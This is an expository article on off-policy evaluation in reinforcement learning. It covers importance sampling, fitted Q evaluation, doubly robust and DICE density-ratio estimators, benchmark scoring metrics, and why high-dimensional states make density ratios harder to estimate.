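# Benchmarks for off-policy evaluation and the difficulty of estimating density ratios in high-dimensional state spaces

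## Judging a policy from data another policy collected

Off-policy evaluation (OPE) estimates how well a decision rule would perform, using only data that other decision rules collected. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to act. A hospital might use years of treatment records to estimate how patients would have fared under a rule that no doctor has followed. A shop might use logs from its old recommender to estimate how well a new one would perform before switching it on.

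Researchers have proposed dozens of estimators for this problem and compare them on benchmarks, mostly sets of simulated tasks in which anyone can run the new rule to find the right answer. One family of estimators learns a density ratio, which measures how often the new rule would reach a given situation relative to how often that situation appears in the data. These estimators have attractive theory but uneven benchmark results. Dimension, the count of numbers needed to describe a situation, is a plausible cause, but the case for this explanation is more complicated than it first appears.

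### States, rewards and the value of a policy

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step an agent observes a state $s$, chooses an action $a$ and receives a reward $r$. The environment then moves to a next state $s'$ with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) gives two examples: the state could be a robot's sensor readings and the action a motor command, or the state could be a patient's vital signs and the action a treatment choice. A policy, $\pi(a\mid s)$, assigns a probability to every action in every state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, which is the sequence of states, actions and rewards.

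Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its worth. The policy value is the expected discounted sum of rewards over a horizon of $H$ steps:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of a target policy, $\pi$, from data collected by a behaviour policy, $\pi_b$. The behaviour policy may well be a mixture, such as the habits of forty physicians.

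The simplest way to estimate $V(\pi)$ is to run $\pi$ many times and average the returns. Jiang and Li (2016) note in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that this can be expensive, risky, unethical or illegal. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) note that clinicians would hesitate to treat a patient even with a fully trained policy, and that using a half-trained one would be unacceptable. Testing a sales chatbot poses a milder problem, since every trial takes up a person's time.

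We also can't replay the log with the new policy in charge, because the log holds a reward only for the action that the behaviour policy took. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (2026) gives this as the reason for needing OPE. If the target policy would have chosen a different drug on day two, the log doesn't show what that drug would have done or what state the patient would have been in on day three. The missing state is the worse problem because it affects every later step.

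### Reweighting whole trajectories

Importance sampling (IS) corrects for the mismatch by reweighting the recorded outcomes. Suppose there is a single decision between two actions. The behaviour policy picks each with probability 0.5, and the target policy picks the first with probability 0.9. The first action is then 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as common under the target policy as in the data, and the second is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times as common. If the first action gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 0, the logged rewards average 0.5. Multiplying each reward by its action's ratio before averaging gives 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9, which is the target policy's average reward.

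With a sequence of decisions the weight becomes a product. The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its first state times, at each step, the policy's probability for the action and the environment's probability for the next state. Divide the trajectory's probability under the target policy by its probability under the behaviour policy and all the environment's terms cancel, because the environment works the same way under both. Only the action probabilities remain. With $n$ recorded trajectories, the estimator is

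$$\hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho^{i}_{0:H-1}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t r^i_t,\qquad \rho_{0:t}=\prod_{k=0}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_k\mid s_k)}{\pi_b(a_k\mid s_k)}$$

If $\pi_b$ is known, this estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average over repeated datasets. Jiang and Li also point out that it does not depend on the size of the state space. Whether a state consists of three numbers or three million, the formula uses only the action probabilities.

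Multiplying the per-step weights makes the variance of their product grow rapidly with the number of steps. In the two-action example, the squared weight averages 0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64 per step. If the probabilities are the same at every step, these averages multiply, and after 25 steps the mean squared weight is 1.64²⁵, or about 235,000. The mean weight is still 1, so nearly all trajectories have weights close to zero and a few have very large ones. A typical trajectory, with the favoured action in 12 or 13 of its 25 steps, has a weight below 0.00001. A trajectory with the favoured action at all 25 steps has a weight of 2.4 million, and the behaviour policy produces one in every 33.5 million on average. Reducing the standard error of the average weight to 0.1 would take some 23 million trajectories, even with only two actions and two policies that are not wildly different. *Breaking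 the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) calls this problem the curse of horizon.

There are cheap improvements. Per-decision (or step-wise) IS multiplies the reward at step $t$ only by the ratios up to step $t$, since later actions cannot have affected it:

$$\hat V_{\text{PDIS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t \rho^{i}_{0:t}\, r^i_t$$

In the example, the mean squared weight on the fifth step's reward falls from 235,000 under the trajectory-wise formula to 1.64⁵, or about 12, but the weight on the last reward stays the same.

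Weighted IS divides by the sum of the weights, $\sum_i \rho^i$, where the plain version divides by $n$. When the rare trajectories with large weights are missing from the data, the weights add up to far less than $n$, and dividing by their sum corrects the scale. This introduces some bias. With a single trajectory, the weight cancels and the estimate is that trajectory's return, which is an unbiased estimate of the behaviour policy's value rather than the target policy's. The estimate approaches the correct value as the number of trajectories grows. This normalisation can also be combined with separate weights for each step, and Jiang and Li treat that form as the most practical of the group.

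Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, justify accepting some bias by noting that mean squared error is variance plus squared bias. When variance runs to six figures, a little bias is worth accepting to reduce it. For one-step problems such as recommendation, however, *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) argues for an additive correction that keeps the plain estimator unbiased and whose best size can be computed from the log. None of these methods removes the exponential growth of variance with the horizon, which Liu and colleagues regard as unavoidable in general for both the plain and the weighted estimators.

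All of these formulas also divide by $\pi_b$, which logs often don't record. Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, note that recording action probabilities may be impossible when the behaviour policy mixes machine learning with hard-coded business logic. The usual substitute is behaviour cloning, which trains a model to predict the logged actions and uses its probabilities instead. This reintroduces bias into an estimator valued mainly for being unbiased. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) mixes the cloned policy with uniformly random choice, which gets a weight of 0.05. The mixture keeps the denominators away from zero, where a single record could dominate the estimate.

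### Learning a value function or a simulator

Another approach drops the weights and uses regression. Write $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ for the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. This function satisfies the Bellman equation, by which the value of a state-action pair equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands next. Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) turns the equation into a loop. It starts from $\hat Q_0 = 0$. In round $k$ it computes, for every recorded transition $(s,a,r,s')$, the number

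$$y = r + \gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,\hat Q_{k-1}(s',a')$$

and then fits $\hat Q_k(s,a)$ to these numbers by least squares. The first round learns immediate rewards, the second learns two steps' worth, and so on. If every step pays 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the fitted values run 1, 1.9, 2.71 and climb towards 10. At the end, one averages $\hat Q$ over the recorded starting states, with the actions drawn from $\pi$.

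The behaviour policy does not appear in this loop. The next action $a'$ comes from the target policy, so there is no ratio to compute and no product of ratios that could explode. But the loop repeatedly evaluates $\hat Q$ at pairs $(s',a')$ that may never occur in the log, where its value depends on how the fitted function extrapolates.

Model-based evaluation fits a model that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action, then runs the target policy inside the model and averages the simulated returns. Fu and colleagues use deep neural networks for this, trained to maximize the likelihood of the recorded next states and rewards. The approach is appealing because it simulates an experiment that could not be run on the real system. However, the model has to predict every component of the next state, and small errors early in a simulated run can lead to states that occur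 in neither the data nor the real system.

Both methods have low variance, but their estimates are biased if the chosen class of functions cannot represent the true values or dynamics, and in general the data do not show how large the bias is. Jiang and Li called regression-based methods "not trustworthy" for this reason. They were judging the methods' guarantees, and FQE in particular has since done better in benchmarks than their judgement would suggest.

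### Combining the two

A doubly robust estimator starts from a learned value function and uses importance weights only to correct its errors. In the earlier single-decision example with ratios 1.8 and 0.2, if both actions now have a reward of 10, plain IS gives 18 for one record and 2 for the next, which average 10. If a rough reward model predicts 9 for either action, the doubly robust estimate adds the weighted prediction error to 9, giving 9 + 1.8 × (10 − 9) = 10.8 for one record and 9 + 0.2 × (10 − 9) = 9.2 for the other. The average is still 10 even though the model is wrong, and the spread is one tenth as large.

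Jiang and Li extended this idea, which others had worked out for single decisions, to sequences. Working backwards from the end of a trajectory, with $\hat V_{\text{DR}} = 0$ after the last step, they compute

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}^{(t)} = \hat V(s_t) + \rho_t\Big(r_t + \gamma \hat V_{\text{DR}}^{(t+1)} - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

where $\rho_t$ is the ratio for step $t$ alone and $\hat V(s_t)$ is the average of $\hat Q(s_t,\cdot)$ over the target policy's actions. Set $\hat Q$ to zero everywhere and the formula collapses to per-decision IS. The name refers to there being two chances to get it right: the estimate is sound if either the behaviour policy's probabilities or the learned values are.

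Some variance remains even with a perfect $\hat Q$. Jiang and Li's analysis shows that the correction cancels the noise from the random choice of action, but the accumulated weights still multiply the noise from random rewards and transitions. The estimate is guaranteed to be unbiased only if neither $\hat Q$ nor the target policy depends on the trajectories used in the formula, and the requirement on the target policy applies to plain IS too. These conditions are easy to violate, for example by learning a new policy from a log and then testing it on the same log.

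Thomas and Brunskill added a weighted doubly robust estimator, which normalises the importance weights as weighted IS does, and MAGIC, which blends the weighted doubly robust estimate with a purely model-based one to minimise mean squared error. The weighted doubly robust estimator is now common enough that the medical study with the cloned behaviour policy reports it alongside model-based, FQE and weighted IS estimates to "triangulate policy value". Having four estimates is better than having one, but they are not independent, because the weighted doubly robust estimate uses FQE values and importance weights.

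### Weighting single steps

Marginalized importance sampling (MIS) avoids the product of ratios. Liu and colleagues motivate it with states arranged in a circle, where the agent moves one place clockwise or counterclockwise at each step. The agent moves clockwise under the behaviour policy with the same probability that it moves counterclockwise under the target policy. Over a long run, the two policies produce very different trajectories, and the IS weights explode. Yet by symmetry both policies spend equal time in every state, so correcting the average reward only requires accounting for the different choice of action at a single step, regardless of how the agent got there.

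The quantity that captures this is the occupancy, the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state-action pair (here with no limit on the number of steps):

$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a\mid\pi)$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. Write $d^{D}(s,a)$ for the frequency of the pair in the data. The density ratio is

$$w(s,a) = \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{D}(s,a)}$$

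and the policy value follows from reweighting single recorded rewards:

$$V(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r)\sim D}\big[w(s,a)\,r\big]$$

In a simple example with two states, the reward is 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, whatever the action. The first state makes up 80 per cent of the data and the second 20 per cent. Under the target policy, those shares would be 30 and 70 per cent.

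| | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency in the data | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Occupancy under the target policy | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Density ratio | 0.375 | 3.5 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 |

The raw average reward in the data is 0.2. The reweighted average is 0.8 × 0.375 × 0 + 0.2 × 3.5 × 1 = 0.7 per step, which is what the target policy earns. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this gives a policy value of 70. The mean squared ratio is about 2.6 whether the trajectories last 25 steps or 25,000.

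Liu and colleagues also show that the density ratio at a given time is the average of the product weight over all trajectories that pass through the same state and action at that time. Averaging cannot increase variance, but it reduces it only if different trajectories reach the same state and action. If each state recorded its entire history, no two different histories would share a state, so there would be nothing to average and the ratio for that step would equal the product weight.

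Liu and colleagues claim the smaller variance only "when ignoring the estimation error" of the ratio. The ratios in the table were given, but in practice nobody has run the target policy, so its occupancy is unknown. An evaluator has to infer the ratio from the behaviour data alone, using the transitions between states. The DICE methods, which are central to the benchmark results, do this by optimisation and without knowing the behaviour policy. Any error in the ratio affects the estimate of the policy's value. If a method learned a ratio of 2.5 for the second state, where the true ratio is 3.5, it would report 0.5 per step instead of 0.7.

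### Coverage

Every estimator so far relies on coverage, the degree to which the data include what the target policy would do. If the second state's share of the data falls from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, its density ratio rises from 3.5 to 70 and the mean squared ratio rises from 2.6 to 49. The estimate then depends largely on one record in a hundred. At zero per cent the ratio is undefined, and no reweighting can recover the unobserved reward. FQE and model-based evaluation would still return an estimate, which is arguably worse because it would be pure extrapolation but look like any other estimate.

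Thomas and Brunskill state the usual requirement for IS, that the target policy must give zero probability to any action to which the behaviour policy gives zero probability. This typically rules out data from a deterministic behaviour policy. MIS has a weaker requirement. The data must contain the state-action pairs that the target policy visits, but the behaviour policy need not have visited them in the same order. Theoretical work measures coverage with a concentrability coefficient, which in one common version is the largest value of the density ratio. Steier explains that, in learning from fixed data, a large coefficient increases the amount of data required however simple the problem is otherwise, and an infinite one makes consistent policy improvement impossible without further assumptions. For evaluation, the data need to cover only the parts of the state space that the target policy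 visits.

Good coverage of the recorded variables may not be enough. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists coverage, which it calls positivity, as one of several assumptions. Another is that no unrecorded factor influenced both the choice of action and its outcome. This assumption fails if a doctor gives the stronger drug to patients who look ill and the hospital does not record how patients look. The survey presents a fitted value function, cumulative ratios, a fitted transition model and a marginal density ratio as ways to estimate the same quantity. All four fail when the assumptions behind that quantity fail, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the data were adequate.

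### Scoring an estimator

Comparing estimators requires the target policy's true value, which a simulator can closely approximate by running the policy many times. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, run each target policy 10,000 times and use the average return as the true value. A comparison also requires a measure of each estimate's distance from that value.

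Absolute error is $|V(\pi)-\hat V(\pi)|$, in the units of the reward. Fu and colleagues prefer it to squared error because a few terrible estimates dominate a squared average. Relative mean squared error, which Voloshin and colleagues use, divides the squared error by the squared true value and averages over repeated datasets:

$$\text{relative MSE} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\big(\hat V_j(\pi)-V(\pi)\big)^2}{V(\pi)^2}$$

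The division makes tasks with different reward scales comparable, though the measure misbehaves when the true value is close to zero.

Often the question is a different one. Someone has a pool of candidate policies and wants the best, and then the order matters more than the numbers. Rank correlation (Spearman's coefficient) replaces the true values and the estimates by their ranks and computes the ordinary correlation between the two lists:

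$$\rho_{\text{rank}} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}\big(\operatorname{rank}(V),\operatorname{rank}(\hat V)\big)}{\sigma\big(\operatorname{rank}(V)\big)\,\sigma\big(\operatorname{rank}(\hat V)\big)}$$

Rank correlation runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. *HOPE* (2023), a paper on OPE for e-learning and health care, gives the formula in this form. The version in Fu and colleagues' appendix leaves out the conversion to ranks, though their text describes it correctly.

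Regret@k is the value of the best candidate policy minus the value of the best one among the $k$ that the estimator ranks highest. It is useful when a team can test $k$ policies in the real environment. With $k = 1$, it is the value lost by choosing the estimator's top-ranked policy without testing it. Many papers divide regret@k by the gap in value between the best and worst candidates, so that 0 means the best pick and 1 the worst.

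These measures can rank estimators in opposite orders. If three policies have true values of 10, 20 and 30, one estimator might return 110, 120 and 130, which are in the right order but each 100 too high, while another returns 21, 20 and 19, which are closer to the true values but in reverse order.

| | Estimates 110, 120, 130 | Estimates 21, 20, 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 100 | 7.3 |
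| Mean relative squared error | 45.4 | 0.45 |
| Rank correlation | 1 | −1 |
| Regret@1 | 0 | 20 |
| Regret@2 | 0 | 10 |

The first estimator's values are too inaccurate to use as forecasts, but it selects the best policy. The second has errors of 11, 0 and 11, which might look acceptable in a table, but it recommends the worst of the three policies. Its estimates are so close together that small errors can change their order. Rank correlation also has a weakness, because it penalises a swap between two poor policies as heavily as a swap between the two best, while regret@k does not count swaps between poor policies.

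DOPE, the benchmark by Fu and colleagues, uses absolute error, regret@k and rank correlation. Later work has kept all three metrics, including *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025). *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) assigns absolute error to evaluating policies and the other two to selecting among them. It adds that a team about to deploy a policy might still need an absolute measure of its quality to judge the cost and danger of deployment. Suppose the policy already in use is worth 25. The first estimator correctly picks the candidate worth 30, but its estimates for all three candidates are far above 25, including the two that are worse than the current policy.

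## How density ratios are learned and why large state spaces should make this harder

Methods that learn the density ratio infer it from the recorded transitions, using a balance that the occupancy of any policy has to satisfy.

### The flow condition

Discounting affects occupancy in the same way as random restarts would. Imagine that after every step the agent carries on with probability $\gamma$ and otherwise begins again from a new starting state. In the long run, its share of time in a pair $(s',a')$ equals the share of steps on which it arrives there, either from a restart or from another pair:

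$$d^{\pi}(s',a') = (1-\gamma)\,d_0(s')\,\pi(a'\mid s') + \gamma\,\pi(a'\mid s')\sum_{s,a}d^{\pi}(s,a)\,P(s'\mid s,a)$$

Here $d_0$ is the distribution of starting states and $P$ gives the transition probabilities. Multiply both sides by any function $f(s',a')$, sum over all pairs, and replace $d^{\pi}$ by $w\,d^{D}$, the density ratio times the frequency in the data. The result is the flow condition:

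$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[w(s,a)\,\big(f(s,a)-\gamma f(s',a')\big)\big] = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{0}\big[f(s_0,a_0)\big]$$

$\mathbb{E}_D$ is the average over recorded transitions and $\mathbb{E}_0$ the average over starting states, with $a'$ and $a_0$ drawn from the target policy. The true ratio meets this condition for every test function $f$. An evaluator can estimate both sides from the log, the starting states and the target policy, without knowing the behaviour policy. Uehara, Huang and Jiang (2019), in *Minimax Weight and Q-Function Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that no other function meets the condition for all $f$ if the data cover every state-action pair and some technical conditions hold.

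In the earlier two-state example, the true ratios are 0.375 and 3.5. Suppose the agent starts in the second state with probability 0.7, and moves there next with probability 0.7 whatever its current state and action. Suppose also that both policies choose actions the same way, and that the first state is too common in the log only because of how the log was compiled. The ratio then depends only on the state, so there are two unknowns, $w_1$ and $w_2$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, setting $f=1$ in both states gives $0.8w_1+0.2w_2=1$, so the ratios must average 1 over the data. Setting $f=1$ in the second state and 0 in the first gives $-0.5544w_1+0.0614w_2=0.007$. The only solution to both equations is $w_1=0.375$ and $w_2=3.5$.

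A problem with two unknown ratios needs two test functions, one with a million state-action pairs needs a million, and one with a continuous state space needs infinitely many, but the logged data for checking them is finite. Practical methods therefore choose a limited class of test functions, called critics or discriminators, and look for the ratio that violates the condition least over that class.

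### Which errors in the ratio matter

The gap between the two sides is the flow residual of a candidate ratio:

$$L(w,f) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_0\big[f(s_0,a_0)\big]-\mathbb{E}_D\big[w(s,a)\big(f(s,a)-\gamma f(s',a')\big)\big]$$

Now take $f$ to be the target policy's own value function, $Q^{\pi}$. By the Bellman equation, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)-\gamma Q^{\pi}(s',a')$ averages to the immediate reward, and the average of $Q^{\pi}$ over the starting states is $V(\pi)$. So

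$$L(w,Q^{\pi}) = (1-\gamma)V(\pi)-\mathbb{E}_D\big[w(s,a)\,r\big]$$

The right-hand side is the true value per step minus the estimated value per step. Liu and colleagues proved this identity for ratios over states, and Uehara and colleagues use the version for state-action pairs. Only one test function determines the error in the value.

A ratio can therefore be badly wrong without affecting the estimated policy value. In the two-state example, an error in the first state's ratio has no effect because the reward there is zero, but learning 2.5 instead of 3.5 for the second state leaves a residual of 0.2 on $Q^{\pi}$, which is an error of 20 in the policy value. A constant ratio of 3.5 in both states also gives the right answer, since 3.5 times the raw average reward of 0.2 is 0.7. Uehara and colleagues show that such a constant always exists when the behaviour policy's average reward is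 not zero. The constant 3.5 fails the test $f=1$, however, because its average over the data is 3.5, not 1.

An evaluator who knew $Q^{\pi}$ could compute the policy value directly and would not need a ratio, so the critic class stands in for the unknown $Q^{\pi}$. If the class contains $Q^{\pi}$, the largest residual over the class is an upper bound on the error per step. A small class that contains $Q^{\pi}$ leaves many acceptable ratios, some of them simple and of low variance. A larger class is more likely to contain $Q^{\pi}$, but it also rules out the simple ratios and makes the residuals noisier. At the extreme, when the critics include all functions of the agent's full history, Uehara and colleagues recover per-decision importance sampling.

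### Comparing pairs of records with a kernel

Liu and colleagues learn a ratio over states and assume a single behaviour policy with known action probabilities. Without discounting, their version of the condition concerns the quantity

$$\Delta = w(s)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)}-w(s')$$

for each record. At the true ratio, $\Delta$ averages zero over all the records that arrive in the same next state. In a large state space this average is hard to take directly, because two records almost never arrive in exactly the same place.

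A kernel gets around this by pooling arrivals that are close together. It is a function $k$ that gives two states a similarity score, and Liu and colleagues use a Gaussian one, which falls from 1 towards 0 with distance. They restrict the test functions to a unit ball of functions built from the kernel. The worst violation over that ball then has an explicit formula:

$$\max_f L(w,f)^2=\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta\,\bar\Delta\,k(s',\bar s')\big]$$

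The average is over pairs of independent records, and bars mark the second record in each pair. If records whose next states are close together have $\Delta$ of the same sign, the products are positive and the loss is large. Training adjusts a network that estimates $w$, with its outputs rescaled to average 1, until these local imbalances cancel. Discounting adds terms for the starting states to the loss.

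The method has no second network to train, but it needs a single known behaviour policy, which is a real restriction. It was originally tested on a taxi simulation with 2,000 states, a pendulum whose state consists of three numbers, and a traffic-light simulation. It beat weighted importance sampling in nearly all of these tests, and in the taxi task it was almost as accurate as running the target policy itself.

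### DualDICE and a change of variables

Nachum, Chow and colleagues (2019), in *DualDICE*, removed that restriction. They start from simple algebra: for positive $m$, the function $\tfrac12 mx^2-nx$ is smallest at $x=n/m$. If $m$ is a state's frequency in the data and $n$ its occupancy under the target policy, the minimiser is the density ratio. In the two-state example:

| | First state | Second state |
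|---|---|---|
| Function to minimise | $0.4x^2-0.3x$ | $0.1x^2-0.7x$ |
| Minimiser | 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 | 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 |
| Rise in the function if $x$ is off by 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The curve is flatter in the second state, which has less data. In general, the objective constrains the estimated ratio least where data are scarce, which is also where large ratios tend to occur.

Summed over all pairs, the objective is $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_D[x^2]-\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[x]$. The last term is an average over $d^\pi$, from which we have no samples. To avoid needing them, we write $x$ as $\nu(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s',a')]$ for a new function $\nu$. The average then equals $(1-\gamma)\mathbb{E}_0[\nu]$ by the flow condition with $f=\nu$, and estimating it requires only starting states.

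However, the new function $\nu$ is hard to learn because it can be much larger than the density ratio. It is the value function of an imaginary task whose reward is that ratio. In the two-state example, $\nu$ is about 254.1 in the first state and 257.2 in the second. Subtracting 253.7, the discounted average of $\nu$ at the next state, leaves ratios of about 0.4 and 3.5. A 1 per cent error in either value of $\nu$ is about 2.6, or roughly three quarters of the larger ratio. The problem gets worse as $\gamma$ approaches 1, because the average of $\nu$ over the starting states is the mean squared ratio divided by $1-\gamma$. *GradientDICE* (Zhang, Liu and Whiteson, 2020) cites evidence that DualDICE becomes unstable as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

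There is one more obstacle, which is that the objective squares an average over next states, while the log usually holds a single next state for each state-action pair. If an action leads with equal chance to a state worth 0 or one worth 2, the average is 1 and its square is 1, but squaring each outcome first gives an average of 2. Nachum and colleagues avoid the square with the identity $\tfrac12x^2=\max_\zeta\,(x\zeta-\tfrac12\zeta^2)$, where the maximum is at $\zeta=x$. This introduces a second function, $\zeta(s,a)$, and produces a saddle-point problem:

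$$\min_{\nu}\max_{\zeta}\;\mathbb{E}_D\Big[\zeta(s,a)\big(\nu(s,a)-\gamma\nu(s',a')\big)-\tfrac12\zeta(s,a)^2\Big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_0\big[\nu(s_0,a_0)\big]$$

Each training step changes $\zeta$ to raise the objective and $\nu$ to lower it. At the solution, $\zeta$ is the density ratio and no change in $\nu$ can lower the objective. This last property is the flow condition with $\nu$ as the test function.

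In the taxi task, where matrix algebra gives the exact solution, DualDICE did about as well as an older method that uses per-step action ratios. With neural networks, it did much better than that method on Cartpole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Reacher (moving a two-jointed arm to a target). In their standard versions, a Cartpole state has only four numbers and a Reacher state has eleven. Nachum and colleagues also bound the mean squared error by the sum of an approximation error, an optimisation error and a sampling error. Flexible networks reduce the approximation error, but they concede that the optimisation error is then difficult to characterise. They prove fast convergence only when both functions are linear in fixed features.

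### One objective behind the DICE family

DualDICE needs $\gamma<1$. *GenDICE* (2020) extended the approach to undiscounted problems, with constraints that keep the ratios positive and make them average 1. Training converges reliably when the objective is convex in one function and concave in the other, but Zhang and colleagues showed that GenDICE can lose this property when a network squares its output to keep the ratios positive, as is usual. In their example, with one state and two actions, both ratios should be 1. If the network's outputs reach zero while the other variables have certain values, every gradient vanishes and training stops with both ratios at 0. GradientDICE replaces the objective with one that needs no positivity constraint, but its proof of convergence covers only linear functions.

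Yang, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Policy Evaluation via the Regularized Lagrangian*, showed that these methods are variants of one problem. Choose the ratio that maximises the reweighted reward, subject to the flow condition. Since only one ratio satisfies the condition, there is nothing left to maximise, and this turns out to be useful. Writing the condition as a penalty, with a value function $Q$ as its multiplier, gives

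$$\max_{\zeta}\min_{Q}\;\mathbb{E}_D\big[\zeta(s,a)\,r\big]+L(\zeta,Q)$$

At the solution, $\zeta$ is the density ratio and $Q$ is $Q^\pi$. In practice this form is hard to train because it lacks curvature. The simplest example is the function $xy$, minimised over $x$ and maximised over $y$. Its solution is $x=y=0$, but simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.1 spiral outwards, and after 1,000 steps the point is about 145 times as far from the solution as it started. Subtracting $\tfrac12y^2$ makes the same steps spiral inwards. DICE methods add a similar quadratic or other convex penalty, and differ mainly in where they add it.

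| | Penalty on | Reward in the objective | Ratios kept positive | Ratios made to average 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DualDICE | the ratio | no | no | no |
| GenDICE | the critic | no | yes | yes |
| GradientDICE | the critic | no | no | yes |
| BestDICE | the ratio | yes | yes | yes |

BestDICE is the combination that performed best in Yang and colleagues' experiments. A penalty on the ratio cannot change the ideal solution for $\zeta$, because the flow condition already determines it, but the penalty does distort the learned $Q$. The value estimate should therefore come from the reweighted rewards and not from $Q$. This argument assumes that the functions can take any shape, which is not true of real networks.

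The experiments also complicate the criticism of GenDICE. BestDICE squares the network's output too, and when Yang and colleagues removed this step, training became less stable and the estimates got worse. At least on the small tasks they used, training can evidently converge without a guarantee that it will.

### What the number of dimensions does

In all these methods, the ratio is a function of the whole state. Two calculations suggest why a state with more numbers should make the ratio harder to estimate. They compare two standard simulated tasks, swinging up a pole on a cart, where the state has five numbers, and running with a humanoid body, where it has 67.

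Suppose that the coordinates of the state are independent Gaussians with variance 1, and that each has mean 0 in the data and 0.5 under the target policy. For one coordinate, the mean squared ratio is $e^{0.25}$, or about 1.28. The ratios multiply across independent coordinates, so for $d$ coordinates the mean squared ratio is $e^{0.25d}$. Marginalized importance sampling was designed to avoid a product of ratios over time steps, but this product over coordinates has the same exponential growth.

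The other calculation concerns how much data learning requires. A standard result in nonparametric statistics is that if all we know about a function of $d$ variables is that it has two bounded derivatives, no method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than $n^{-2/(4+d)}$ with $n$ data points. Halving the error then takes $2^{(4+d)/2}$ times as much data, compared with four times as much for a model with a fixed number of parameters.

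| | 5 dimensions | 67 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared ratio in the Gaussian example | 3.5 | 19 million |
| Median ratio among the recorded states | 0.54 | 0.00023 |
| Median ratio among the target policy's states | 1.9 | 4,300 |
| Share of records that carries half the total weight | 1 in 8 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Extra data needed to halve the error at smoothness 2 | 23 times | 5 × 10¹⁰ times |

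The rate is slow because estimating a function at a point without assuming its form requires averaging over nearby data, and in 67 dimensions hardly any data is nearby. Liu and colleagues, for example, set the width of their kernel to the median distance between data points. If the coordinates are independent Gaussians, the middle 80 per cent of pairs have similarity scores between 0.35 and 0.83 in five dimensions, but between 0.54 and 0.67 in 67 dimensions. With almost all pairs about equally similar in the larger space, a local imbalance is hard to detect from the loss.

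### The best accuracy any estimator can reach

Efficiency theory concerns how small an estimator's error can be, which helps separate the difficulty of the problem from the weaknesses of particular methods. *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (Xie, Ma and Wang, 2019) covers the case of a finite set of states and a known behaviour policy. Its estimator computes the target policy's state distribution one step at a time, multiplying the estimate for each step by transition frequencies from the logged data, reweighted by action ratios. The mean squared error grows at most with the cube of the horizon, whereas the error of plain importance sampling grows exponentially.

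The main term of their error bound contains the squared state ratio but not the number of states. The number of states still matters, because the theorem applies only if the number of trajectories $n$ exceeds $16\log n$ divided by the frequency of the rarest state. With 2,000 equally common states, that requires at least 414,000 trajectories. A state made of 67 yes-or-no features has $1.5\times10^{20}$ possible values, so if most of them can occur, no practical dataset is large enough to meet the condition.

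*Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019) derives a lower bound, for general state spaces, on the error of any well-behaved estimator that assumes no particular form for the value function or the dynamics. This bound generally grows exponentially with the horizon if the next state may depend on the whole history, and polynomially if it depends only on the current state and action. *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019) covers infinite-horizon tasks with fixed dynamics, where the bound falls with the total number of recorded steps. One sufficiently long trajectory can therefore be enough, provided that the density ratio is bounded and the influence of past states fades quickly.

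For $n$ independent transitions, the floor for the mean squared error per step is

$$\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}_D\Big[w(s,a)^2\big(r+\gamma V^\pi(s')-Q^\pi(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

where $V^\pi(s')$ is the average of $Q^\pi(s',\cdot)$ over the target policy's actions. The squared ratio appears here whatever method one uses. With 10,000 records in the two-state example, the floor corresponds to a standard error of 0.007 per step. Reweighting the rewards by the true ratio, with no estimation error at all, gives 0.014. The gap comes from ignoring the value function.

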